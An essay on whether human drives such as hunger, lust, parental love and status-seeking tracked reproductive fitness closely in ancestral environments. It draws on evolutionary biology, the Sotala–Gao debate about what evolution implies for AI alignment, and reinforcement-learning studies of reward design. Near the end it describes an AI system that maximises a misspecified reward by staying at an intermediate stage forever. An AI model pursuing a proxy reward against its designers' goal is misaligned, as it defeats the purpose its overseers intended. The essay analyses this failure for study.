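In both views so far, people's drives served them well as foragers, and the disagreement is about what happened later. A third possibility is that hunger, sexual desire, parental love and the wish for status were only rough guides to fitness even before farming. No single school defends this view, which draws on biologists who doubt that selection perfects every trait, critics of evolutionary psychology, demographers and people arguing about AI. Several of these writers would probably reject the combined view.

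Supporters of this view would have to show that drives fell well short in ancestral environments, compared with an alternative that selection could have produced. Suppose forager parents raised 3 children to adulthood on average, but would have raised 3.3 if they had been inclined to divide food differently between older and younger children. In the simple model in which a 1% advantage takes about 1,400 generations to spread through a population, this 10% advantage would take about 145. Parents with the better inclination should therefore have replaced the others long ago. If they didn't because no mutation could have produced that inclination, then the comparison doesn't support the view. Supporters would therefore also have to explain why a better design was possible but didn't spread.

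### Traits that selection did not perfect

*The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, by Gould and Lewontin (1979), is the best-known attack on the idea that selection perfects each trait. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that they seem designed for the purpose, but resting a dome on arches always creates such spaces. A trait may similarly be a by-product of other traits. Affection for puppies, for example, might be a by-product of parental love and might never have helped anyone reproduce.

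Gould and Lewontin criticize an "adaptationist programme" that, they say, had dominated evolutionary thought in England and the United States for forty years. Its followers divide an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each. When a trait looks worse than it could be, they explain the defect as a compromise with some other demand, so even imperfection counts as adaptation. For example, a forager who hunts large animals might often come home with nothing while his children go hungry. He may be gaining status that will bring him more children later, but a researcher who always accepts such explanations will never find a drive that tracked fitness poorly.

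This criticism removes a reason to assume a close fit, but it is not evidence of a loose one. Lewontin wrote in 1998 that "we cannot know" how cognition evolved, and added "Tough luck". The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes the remark in *Life After Evolutionary Psychology* (Downes and colleagues, 2007), a review symposium. If Lewontin is right, nobody can know that ancestral drives were loose proxies either. Biologists also criticised the article. Queller (1995) parodied its title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* and called it a "rhetorical programme".

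### Urges of different ages

The symposium reviewed *Adapting Minds* (2005), in which the philosopher David Buller argues against the evolutionary psychology of Tooby, Cosmides, Symons and their allies, including the psychologist David Buss. Buller's argument most relevant to how well drives tracked fitness is in his later Scientific American article, *Evolution of the Mind*. Buss treats brief affairs and lasting partnerships as products of one integrated set of adaptations, which unconsciously weighs the reproductive benefits of each. Buller thinks that lust and pair bonding evolved at different times and for different purposes. Chimpanzees and bonobos are highly promiscuous, so the human line probably started with a form of lust that promoted promiscuous mating, and the emotions that support lasting bonds came later. People therefore have "competing psychological urges", and no inherited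 calculation determines which one they should follow.

However, inner conflict does not necessarily lead to bad choices, because selection can adjust the strength of an old urge after a new one appears. If men whose lust often broke up their partnerships raised fewer children, weaker lust or stronger attachment should have spread. In Buller's history, selection had to add attachment to a motive suited to another way of mating, which makes a poor balance between the two more plausible than in Buss's history. But Buller does not estimate how much the conflict reduced fitness.

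Buller also doubts that selection built specialised mental mechanisms directly. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, he compares the brain with the immune system. People inherit a process for making antibodies, but the infections they meet determine which antibodies they have. Similarly, the brain starts with a surplus of connections, and experience prunes them into specialised circuits. Infants, for example, seem to prefer any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and full face recognition develops from that bias.

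Jealousy shows what this might mean for a drive. In questionnaires, more men than women say that a partner's sexual infidelity would upset them more than the partner's emotional attachment to someone else. Buss attributes this to an evolved difference between the sexes. Buller suggests that both sexes have the same capacity for jealousy, which responds to whatever they believe threatens the relationship. In his view, their answers differ because they have learned different beliefs about what men's and women's affairs usually mean. Only about a quarter of German men find sexual infidelity more upsetting, and Buss and colleagues describe German culture as more relaxed about sex than American culture.

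If Buller is right, jealousy tracked fitness only as well as people judged which affairs would end a partnership. It may have worked better than a fixed response when they judged correctly, and worse when custom misled them. Flexibility by itself therefore does not imply that a drive tracked fitness loosely. Behavioural ecologists rely on much the same flexibility to argue that drives tracked it closely.

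A similar dispute concerns parental love. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepchildren are at greater risk of abuse than genetic children, which suggests that parental love responds to kinship. Buller argues that how parents treat a child depends on whether they want it, and cites lower rates of infanticide in adoptive households than in households with genetic parents. In the symposium, Laland, who found most of Buller's book compelling, objects that kinship may have its effect by making parents want the child. Daly and Wilson have also replied at length, according to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?*.

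Laland would settle the question by measuring how much kinship explains the variation in abuse and infanticide, after controlling for other factors. That would show how strongly parental love responds to kinship, but not how much its errors reduced the number of descendants parents left. Adoption shows that parents can love an unrelated child. How much this affected the fitness of ancestral parents depends on how often unrelated infants came into their care.

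### A past that kept changing

If conditions changed often enough, drives might never have caught up with them, even if better designs were available. In his reply to the reviewers, Buller says that humans evolved through such variable environments that the specialised circuits in their brains varied greatly too. In *Darwin in Mind*, Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011) report that the Pleistocene was far from stable and that even its pattern of variation kept changing. The first members of the genus *Homo* lived in a very different world from their late Pleistocene descendants, and modern humans of 150,000 years ago led very different lives from people of 40,000 years ago.

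Suppose it was best to carry 10 kilograms of fat in cold periods and 4 in warm ones. A fixed appetite that kept people at the average of 7 would leave them 3 kilograms too light in the cold and 3 too heavy in the warmth. An appetite that increased in the cold would do better than any fixed one, and if selection produced it, the changing climate would cause little loss. A variable past therefore causes a large loss only in drives that could not adjust to conditions and that selection could not alter in time.

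Selection may often have been fast enough to correct a drive that fit poorly. Bolhuis and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,500 estimates of the strength of selection, drawn from 63 studies of 62 species. At the median strength, a trait would change by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or roughly 600 years in humans. They also report that selection may have affected as much as 10% of human genes in the last 50,000 years, including many that are active in the brain. These findings count against the claim that modern people have Stone Age minds, but they also make it less likely that a badly fitting drive would have lasted. The main objection is that such change requires selection to keep favoring the same direction. If warm and cold centuries alternated, a population could have spent much of its time adapting to conditions that had just ended.

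Bolhuis and colleagues deny that there was one stable past environment for drives to fit, but they do not conclude that human behaviour served fitness badly. Behaviour could still have served fitness well in each of many different past environments. Two of the group, Laland and Brown, had earlier called it a "truism" that all organisms experience some adaptive lag, but they too expect little of it in humans.

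It is also hard to say exactly which problems the drives had to solve. Buller points out that "attract a mate" is too general a description, since bowerbirds do it by building decorated bowers and hangingflies by offering captured prey. Describing the human problem more precisely would require knowledge of ancestral social life, and fossils reveal very little about it. Living foragers are a limited guide because they vary considerably, even within the parts of Africa where early humans lived. Anyone who claims that the drives fit these problems, whether closely or loosely, needs this missing information.

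### Consequences that come too late to notice

One argument that drives were always imperfect comes from evolutionary demography. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, point out that an act's effects on fitness may not appear for many generations. No organism has complete information about those effects, so all organisms must choose by imperfect proxies. The paper treats adaptive lag as a separate matter, so on this account drives would be imperfect even if the environment had never changed.

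Selection can shape a behavior according to its delayed effects, as it did with the number of eggs kestrels lay. The ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can, on average, feed the most young. Researchers have tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Kestrels given extra chicks raised more young that season, as if they had been laying too few eggs. But the larger broods made the parents less likely to survive and breed again, which reduced their lifetime fitness. Kestrels presumably cannot foresee this harm when they lay, but selection favored smaller broods because birds that overworked left fewer descendants.

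A drive can rely on a proxy and still track fitness well. Thirst, for example, responds to the state of the blood, and under most conditions it is an excellent guide to when to drink. Drives probably tracked fitness less closely where the effects of a choice came late and depended heavily on luck, as with how many children to raise or how much to risk for higher rank. Selection still responds to such effects, but conditions may change before they arrive, and chance can hide small fitness differences between variants of a drive. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder do not estimate how much this looser tracking reduced fitness.

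### Shifting traits and mixed desires

In the debate about AI, Kaj Sotala questions whether selection ever had a single target that human drives could have matched. His *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* describes evolution as favouring different traits at different times. For example, dark moths spread in sooty English cities but lost their advantage when the pollution fell. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while their neighbours have no antidote. Once every survivor is immune, the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it and then the antidote. Making the toxin then becomes useful again.

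Sotala treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as a fixed goal of evolution. We should therefore expect people to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, including sex, having and caring for children, and many others, such as making art. How much weight people give each desire depends on their circumstances. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden, tend to want smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work.

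Sotala concludes that people who put other things before children are behaving much as their ancestors did, since foragers also limited the size of their families, sometimes by infanticide. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to forager-like attitudes. If so, the same mixture of desires is still working as it did then. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of the people polled neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78% had or wanted them.

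This is good evidence that people have long had competing desires, but it does not show that those desires reduced fitness. A forager mother who could carry only one small child might have had more surviving children by having fewer. If so, the drives of both foragers and farmers may have tracked fitness well. Infanticide is also an imperfect precedent for contraception because, as a commenter on the essay objects, pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of the mother's energy. Sotala replies that the two were never meant to be exactly equivalent.

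### Gao's reply and the two forms of the argument

In a comment, the AI researcher Leo Gao agrees with most of Sotala's facts about evolution but thinks the changing traits have something in common. Selection favoured dark moths and then light ones because each survived and reproduced better at the time. Gao compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic might win early in training and fail once opponents learn to defend against it, but winning remains the goal throughout. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's rewards consistently push it towards winning positions, whereas selection gave people many motives, only some of which concern offspring.

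Gao mainly replies that the old drives persist but no longer have the consequences they "reliably caused" in the ancestral environment. The only evidence Gao offers for that earlier reliability is a guess that even foragers have more than enough children to replace themselves. That is a low standard, because any population that lasts must roughly replace itself over the long run, even if its drives are merely adequate.

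Sotala distinguishes two forms of the argument from evolution. According to the weak form, a behaviour that a process created for one purpose may not serve that purpose after circumstances change, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may fail to pursue it in another. The strong form adds that humans now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its goal until it is practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. Gao says the weak form is the whole argument and is sufficient.

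The weak form requires only that drives now lead to different things, not that they tracked fitness closely in ancestral environments. The strong form depends more on the past, because the modern departure would be smaller if ancestral drives already tracked fitness poorly. But Sotala's case against the strong form rests mainly on how familiar old motives still seem. Modern readers can follow what drives the characters in Homer, and Sotala thinks ancient people would have understood the wish to eradicate a disease. Gao uses the same example to show how suddenly old motives can produce new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but for most of history nobody could act on them by eradicating smallpox. Any forager could recognise the motives of a doctor who spent years on that campaign and had no children, but this doesn't show how much such motives raised or lowered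 the number of descendants foragers had.

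## What counts as tracking fitness well

Much of the disagreement about how well ancestral drives tracked fitness comes from writers using different standards. Gao asks only whether foragers had enough children to replace themselves, whereas TekhneMakre compares what people do with what they could have done. A forager's appetite could easily meet Gao's standard but not TekhneMakre's.

### Four standards

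The most demanding standard is the best behaviour imaginable. It compares a forager who has a strong appetite for honey with someone who always does whatever would yield the most fitness, and who therefore knows which trees hold honey, which branches will break and which of her children will fall ill. No animal could meet this standard.

It is fairer to compare her with the best organism that selection could have built. If human eyes cannot tell a rotten branch from a sound one, climbing for honey may be her best policy even if she occasionally falls. Biologists usually mean something like this when they call a trait "locally optimal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a locally optimal trait as one superior to any alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism.

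A weaker standard is that the forager's appetite did better than existing rivals, which is all that Tooby and Cosmides's definition of an adaptation requires. People may also say that a drive tracked fitness when they mean only that the two were correlated, so that across many situations the forager wanted more strongly the things that did more for her fitness. Correlation is a separate standard rather than a weaker one, because a drive that correlates highly with fitness can still lead to bad choices, and a drive with no correlation can lead to perfect ones.

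### A drive that ranks well and chooses badly

Suppose a forager can eat one of five foods each day, and she eats whichever one her drive scores highest. The table shows the fitness each food yields and the scores two possible drives assign to it.

| Food | Fitness | Drive A's score | Drive B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Roots | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Berries | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Nuts | 4 | 5 | 1 |
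| Meat | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Drive A puts the foods in almost the right order. Its rank correlation with fitness is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But it leads her to eat nuts, which are worth 4, when she could have had meat, which is worth 10, so she loses 60% of the available fitness. If she chose at random, she would average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10) / 5 = 4, so Drive A does no better than chance. Drive B puts the four poorer foods in exactly the wrong order, and its rank correlation is zero. But it leads her to choose meat every time, so she loses no fitness.

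The correlation is misleading here because it counts mistakes among foods she would never eat and ignores how much better meat is than nuts. It becomes more informative when the options vary. On days without meat, Drive A leads her to nuts, the best food left, while Drive B leads her to leaves, the worst. If meat is available one day in ten, a perfect drive would average 4.6, Drive A would average 4, and Drive B would average 1.9. Drive B does better than Drive A only if meat is available on more than a third of days. We therefore need to know how often each set of options came up in the ancestral environment to say how well either drive tracked fitness.

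The example also shows that a drive can spread by doing only slightly better than its existing rivals. If everyone else's appetite led them to berries, Drive A would spread because 4 is more than 3, even where meat was always available and Drive A left the forager with 60% less than they could have had.

### The best design may miss the peak

The best drive that evolution can build may not aim at the outcome with the highest fitness. Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, model traits whose fitness falls more steeply on one side of the peak than on the other. When the same genotype produces trait values that vary somewhat between individuals, selection may favour a value on the gentler side of the peak.

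Suppose that a mother can raise up to five young, but that a litter of six exhausts her and all of them die. Litter size varies within each genotype, so that half of litters match the genotype's average, a quarter have one fewer young and a quarter have one more. Mothers whose genotype averages five young per litter raise only 3.5 on average, because a quarter of their litters have six and die, while those whose genotype averages four raise 4. That is 20% fewer than an ideal mother who always has five, but no genotype with this much variation could do better. Vercken and colleagues tested their model on litter size in guinea pigs, sexual selection in damselflies and the shape of the human lung.

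### Why selection weakens near an optimum

Biologists often describe the relation between a trait and fitness with a bell-shaped curve:

*w* = exp(−(*z* − θ)² / 2ω²)

Here *w* is fitness as a fraction of the maximum, *z* is an individual's value for the trait, such as the strength of its appetite, and θ is the best value. The width of the curve depends on ω², and the wider the curve, the less a given error reduces fitness. For an ω² of 20 times the trait's variance in the population, the table shows how much fitness an individual loses at various distances from the best value, and how much it would gain by being a tenth of a standard deviation closer.

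| Distance from the best value, in standard deviations | Fitness lost | Gain from being 0.1 closer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The same small improvement raises fitness about sixty times as much at three standard deviations as at the last step. Eventually chance matters more than the remaining advantage. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) uses a rule of thumb from population genetics that selection makes almost no difference when 2*Ns* is far below 1, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the advantage. When *N* is 1,000, 2*Ns* is about 30 for the improvement in the top row but only 0.5 for the one in the bottom row.

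We should therefore expect selection to bring a drive close to its best value but not all the way there, even if that value never changes. The loss of fitness from one drive would be small, but people have many drives, and small losses can add up. A person with twenty independent traits, each one standard deviation from its best value, would lose about 39% of the maximum fitness.

### Whose fitness

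The examples so far have involved only one individual's fitness, but most drives affect several parties, and what is best for one can be worse for another.

Conflict can even arise between genes in the same body. Some house mice carry a block of linked genes known as the *t* haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his young, rather than the usual half, because it damages the sperm that lack it. Young that inherit two copies often die before birth, and males that survive are sterile. At 90% transmission, a rare block like this could spread even if males carrying it had up to 44% fewer offspring. Alan Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) describes such conflict as different parts of the genome having different "maximands", or quantities they appear to maximise. Such genes are unusual, so it usually still makes sense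 to speak of an animal's fitness. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, selection tends to push different genes in the same direction, and the rest of the genome tends to suppress the exceptions.

Parents and offspring have a more lasting conflict. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. If another month of milk adds 1 unit to an infant's fitness and reduces a future full sibling's fitness by 1.5, the mother does better to stop, but the infant does better to continue because the sibling's loss counts only half as much for it, or 0.75.

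Biologists have documented a conflict of this kind in the wood ant *Formica exsecta*. Male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker is related to her full sisters by three quarters and to her brothers by one quarter. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Workers destroy many of the queen's sons and raise new queens instead when she has mated with one male. If she has mated with several, the workers are less closely related to their sisters and do not favour them over her sons in this way.

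Male fruit flies can benefit from traits that harm their mates. Substances in a male's semen make his mate lay more eggs soon after mating and make her less willing to mate again, but they also shorten her life. The male can still benefit if she would otherwise have had later young with another male. When experimenters randomly assigned flies to single partners for dozens of generations, each male's reproduction came to depend entirely on his one mate. The males evolved to do less harm, and the populations produced more young.

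Wild and West show by calculation why no behaviour can be best for everyone in such cases. One of two sisters produces *f* offspring while the other helps her, and their relatedness is *r*. If they swapped roles, the breeder's inclusive fitness would change by −*f* + *rf*, and the helper's by *f* − *rf*. With ten offspring and a relatedness of one half, the breeder would lose 5 and the helper would gain 5. Whichever sister breeds, the other would do better by breeding in her place. The conflict disappears only when *r* = 1, as between clones.

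When we say that a drive falls short, we need to specify whose fitness we mean. If a crying infant gets more milk than is best for its mother, her desire to comfort it has reduced her fitness, even though the infant has benefited from its urge to cry. The most we can expect of the two drives is that each is the best response to the other. The same is true of the desire for status. If one man fights hard for rank, his rival may do best by fighting hard too, even though both would have more children if neither fought.

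### Does selection maximise fitness at all?

Even for a single party, selection might not produce the best feasible design. Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project aims to justify the common assumption that it does. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, examines the project's proofs. Grafen shows that every individual has the best feasible phenotype if and only if selection has no differences in fitness to act on and could not favour any feasible alternative. The proofs assume fair inheritance, no mutation, and fitness that does not depend on how common a trait is. A later version covers social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised.

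Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows that populations reach that point or stay there. His main example is the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, and two cause a serious disease. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9 and people with two 0.2. Selection will keep the population at about 20% with one copy, 79% with none and 1% with two. Average fitness is then as high as these two versions of the gene allow, yet four people in five lack the best phenotype. Even if everyone had one copy, half of their children would have none or two.

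Selection can also cycle without lasting improvement. Among side-blotched lizards in California, aggressive males with large territories displace males that guard their mates. Males that sneak matings do well against the aggressive males, and mate-guarders do well against the sneaks. Each type spreads when the type it does well against is common, then gives way to another.

One defence of maximisation is the biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory". A population may stop for a while at an equilibrium like the sickle-cell one, until a new mutation lets it move on, perhaps by protecting against malaria without causing disease. At the final stop, everyone's phenotype is the best response to everyone else's. Birch replies that theory alone cannot show that populations get this far, because they do so only if conditions stay the same for long enough and the right mutations appear.

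Another problem is that inclusive fitness assumes additive effects, which is unlikely to hold exactly in real populations. For example, an animal that gives an alarm call may also reveal its position to a predator, and so benefit less from other animals' calls. The value of a call then depends partly on whether the recipient calls too. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch answers that the assumption holds approximately under weak selection, when the competing designs differ only slightly. If a mutation raises the chance of calling from 0.50 to 0.51, its direct effects are proportional to 0.01. The interaction between two such callers is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

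Grafen has since endorsed this answer in a paper with Samuel Levin. Wild and West add that we should expect small effects as selection approaches an optimum, which fits the flattening of the bell-shaped curve. But Birch claims only that we can use inclusive fitness to identify which small changes count as improvements. How often selection accumulates them, and how close it gets to the best design, remain empirical questions. That seems right, so nobody can show from the theory of inclusive fitness alone that evolved drives closely tracked fitness in ancestral environments.

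### "Optimal given the constraints"

Gould and Lewontin complained that even imperfection gets counted as adaptation. The same complaint applies to the claim that a trait is the best that could be built. If forager mothers seem to wean too late, someone defending that claim can always propose another constraint, such as a shortage of soft food for infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper disagreement behind this complaint. Gould and Lewontin treated constraints as alternatives to explanations by selection, whereas many optimality modelers treat them as background assumptions of any such explanation.

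Orzack and Sober reply that specific models can fail, and that a record of their successes and failures can test the general claim. They distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is enough to explain the trait, which is locally optimal. To support the strongest claim, a model that includes only selection must make accurate quantitative predictions, and adding other influences must not improve them much.

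The model must also fit individuals' behavior. Suppose the best strategy is to hunt on 60% of days and gather on the rest. A population in which 60% of people always hunt and 40% always gather would match the predicted average, although nobody in it followed the best strategy. Orzack and Sober add that if claims for optimality are untestable, so are claims against it, because stories about constraints are as easy to invent as stories about adaptation.

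One model predicts that when few fig wasp mothers lay eggs in a fig, they should produce mainly daughters, because their sons compete mostly with their own brothers for mates. *Adaptationism and Optimality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses an essay in which Herre, Machado and West report that the wasps' sex ratios generally support the model's qualitative predictions but seldom match the predicted numbers. They caution that researchers must test a model's assumptions before drawing conclusions from such a mismatch. This is reasonable, though it gives the model's defenders some room to blame its assumptions when the numbers don't match.

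A more direct method is to fix the alternatives in advance and measure them. *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* does this for viruses that infect bacteria and burst them to release their offspring. Among strains that took different lengths of time to burst the cell, those with intermediate times left the most offspring. According to the paper, optimality theory has "surprisingly little concrete experimental support".

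The reply to the critics therefore succeeds when researchers specify the constraints beforehand and have independent evidence for them. Few studies have met even Orzack and Sober's requirements. Their extensive search of the literature found four papers that did, all about wasps.

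## Whether a drive for fitness itself would have done better

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an animal that wanted only descendants, and fully understood how its actions affected reproduction, would leave more descendants than one that also valued food or sex for their own sake. No animal understands this fully, so economists and computer scientists have also modelled animals with incomplete understanding. In those models, a drive for descendants alone usually does worse than a drive that also responds to the right proxies.

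### Too few births to learn from

Births are a poor guide to behaviour because they are rare and depend heavily on luck. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. The full result of an animal's behaviour also comes only after the animal has died, as *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out.

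Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of a successful birth each year if she lives in one valley and a 20% chance in another. She spends five years in each and counts her children. About 14% of the time she will have had more children in the worse valley, and about 21% of the time she will have had the same number in both. This comparison takes ten of her fertile years, and the difference between the valleys is unusually large. If she had judged them by how well she ate, she would have had thousands of meals to compare.

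In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) models an individual who chooses repeatedly between two gambles without knowing the odds of either. Each outcome is a rate of consumption, which produces offspring at a certain average rate. A simple rule of thumb maximises expected offspring if individuals inherit a taste that values each rate of consumption by the offspring it tends to produce. Individuals who count their own births instead sometimes settle on the worse gamble. The inherited taste in effect gives one individual the experience of many ancestors. Robson (2001) also proved, in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, that any rule that succeeds whatever the odds must behave as if it used this valuation.

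Some animals do learn well from quick feedback. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds' payoff came within 5% of the theoretical maximum, but this doesn't show how well the rewards tracked fitness.

### Correcting an animal's mistakes

An animal could pursue descendants without counting births if it could reason that food keeps it alive to reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels ask how selection should shape an animal that reasons this way but makes mistakes.

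In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it doesn't. It receives an imperfect clue about each probability and turns the clues into estimates. The crucial assumption is that it must use the same rule for all clues, because selection cannot build in knowledge of how reliable each kind is. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutations can easily make some animals like carrots a little more than others do, but that building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be vastly harder.

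The animal values success at 1 and may also get some pleasure, *y*, from eating itself. It therefore eats when

*y* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0

Selection favours the value of *y* that leads to success most often. This value makes the animal indifferent when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good. If the animal's estimates are right at that point, the best *y* is zero and it should care only about success. If it tends to underrate eating when the two choices seem equal, a positive *y*, meaning some pleasure in eating, will improve its decisions.

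In one of their examples, the animal knows *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of *q* is always one third, but the animal's clue about *q* is worthless, so its estimate is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best *y* is then one third. The model's assumptions imply these chances of success:

| Animal | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
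|---|---|
| Values only success | 50.0% |
| Also gets the best amount of pleasure from eating | 52.5% |
| Values only success and knows both probabilities | 55.6% |

Pleasure in eating helps because it prevents more mistaken refusals than it causes mistaken meals. It gives the animal a 5% advantage over one that values only success, which is large by the standards of natural selection. But that advantage closes less than half of the gap between an animal that values only success and one with perfect knowledge, so even the best available drive in this example tracks fitness fairly loosely.

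The best amount of pleasure corrects only what the animal fails to understand, and only in close decisions, so it does not reflect how useful an action is on average. Courtship need not be pleasant if the animal already likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Samuelson and Swinkels explain the common fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one person in a thousand and the rest notice nothing, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand and makes everyone else ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who try it will learn to avoid it. People who cross the swamp safely learn nothing and keep crossing until a snake bites them. Selection should therefore produce a stronger fear of snakes than of poisonous mushrooms, and the fear of snakes should persist even when someone says the swamp is safe.

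*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reaches a more optimistic result. Its model combines two kinds of information: long-run regularities that selection has had time to respond to, such as the value of fatty food, and local facts that only the individual can observe, such as where the food is. Under the paper's assumptions, some inherited set of preferences always leads to the best choice that both kinds of information allow. Suppose past conditions suggest carrying 10 kilograms of fat, while an individual's own evidence suggests 4. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best amount is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 kilograms. An individual who wanted only offspring and knew only the local evidence would choose 4, but an inherited dislike of being far from 10, if it had the right strength, would lead to 8.5.

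This shows that proxies need not be a disadvantage if selection can produce whatever preferences would work best. In both Rayo and Robson's solution and Samuelson and Swinkels's model, individuals value reproductive success as well as something else, so these results support adding proxies to a desire for descendants more strongly than they support having proxies alone.

### Searching for the best reward

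*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to reward. The simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

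The researchers tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the animal for its combinations of hunger and thirst. Each version started without knowing where the food and water were, and had a lifetime of 75,000 steps to learn. The version that ate most had these rewards:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

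The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference in reward was the small penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty as well. Every reward scheme that beat the best scheme based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was too large, animals kept drinking and ate too little.

Given unlimited time, the learning method would find the best behaviour for any reward, so a reward for eating alone would probably have been enough. But in a limited lifetime, an animal rewarded only for eating learns the value of water slowly, because drinking leads to a reward only after the animal has walked to the food. Disliking thirst gives it an immediate reason to drink.

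In a second task, the food was in boxes that the animal had to open, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward schemes made hunger slightly less unpleasant when the animal was opening a box. Animals with this scheme learned to open boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as food appeared, whereas animals with the best fitness-based scheme had to start learning at that point.

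*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) formalizes this approach by defining the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. This reward can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because direct reward is one of the candidates, and the experiments show that it can be strictly better. But "fitness" here means food eaten, which the paper calls a surrogate for reproductive success. Births provide feedback much less often than meals, so rewarding births alone would probably work even worse. The researchers themselves compared the candidate rewards, so the results do not show that mutation and selection would find the best one.

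In 1991, Ackley and Littman used simulated evolution to shape a learner's internal guidance. Evolution set the starting state of two neural networks. One chose actions, and learning changed it during the learner's lifetime according to evaluations from the other, which stayed fixed (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*).

Abrantes and colleagues rewarded simulated animals directly for the survival and copying of their genes. In two simple environments, these animals became better at surviving and reproducing their genes than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, rewarded learners for their own payoff plus each partner's payoff weighted by genetic similarity. The learners came to help one another when Hamilton's rule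 predicts they should. A drive for fitness can therefore work if feedback is accurate and quick. But programmers supplied that feedback, whereas a real animal has no sense organ that detects how many copies of its genes exist. Abrantes and colleagues say their reward is possible only in a simulation, and Rosseau and colleagues' learners received their payoffs immediately.

### When means become ends

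Rewarding a means can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) discusses AI systems that infer people's goals from their choices. Such a system might conclude that someone who eats vegetables for their health likes the taste. In the paper's main example, a system must pass through an unpleasant intermediate stage to reach a valuable goal, and then wait a long time before it can try again.

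Suppose the goal is worth 100, the intermediate stage is worth −1, and each round takes 100 steps. Completing rounds then yields an average of (100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly assign the intermediate stage a reward of 5. Completing rounds earns (100 + 5) / 100 = 1.05 per step, but staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step. A system that maximises this reward will stay there forever, at a true value of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

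This happens when the goal can be reached only rarely but the means can be enjoyed all the time. Reproduction meets both conditions, since a woman can have only so many births but can eat or seek status every day. The result is compatible with the simulations in which rewarding a means helped, because Marklund and colleagues assume a system that has already found the behaviour with the highest reward. Rewarding a means cannot speed up that system's learning, and can only lead it to neglect the goal. Selection limits this danger in animals, because any that enjoyed a means so much that they neglected reproduction would have left few descendants.

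Drives that can be satisfied are probably safer too. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, distinguish replication, which continues across generations, from the bodily goals that serve it within a lifetime. They argue that a bodily drive is more like a minimum requirement to meet than a quantity to maximise. An animal that stops wanting food when full can do something else. This protection is weaker for status, since people who have some often want more.

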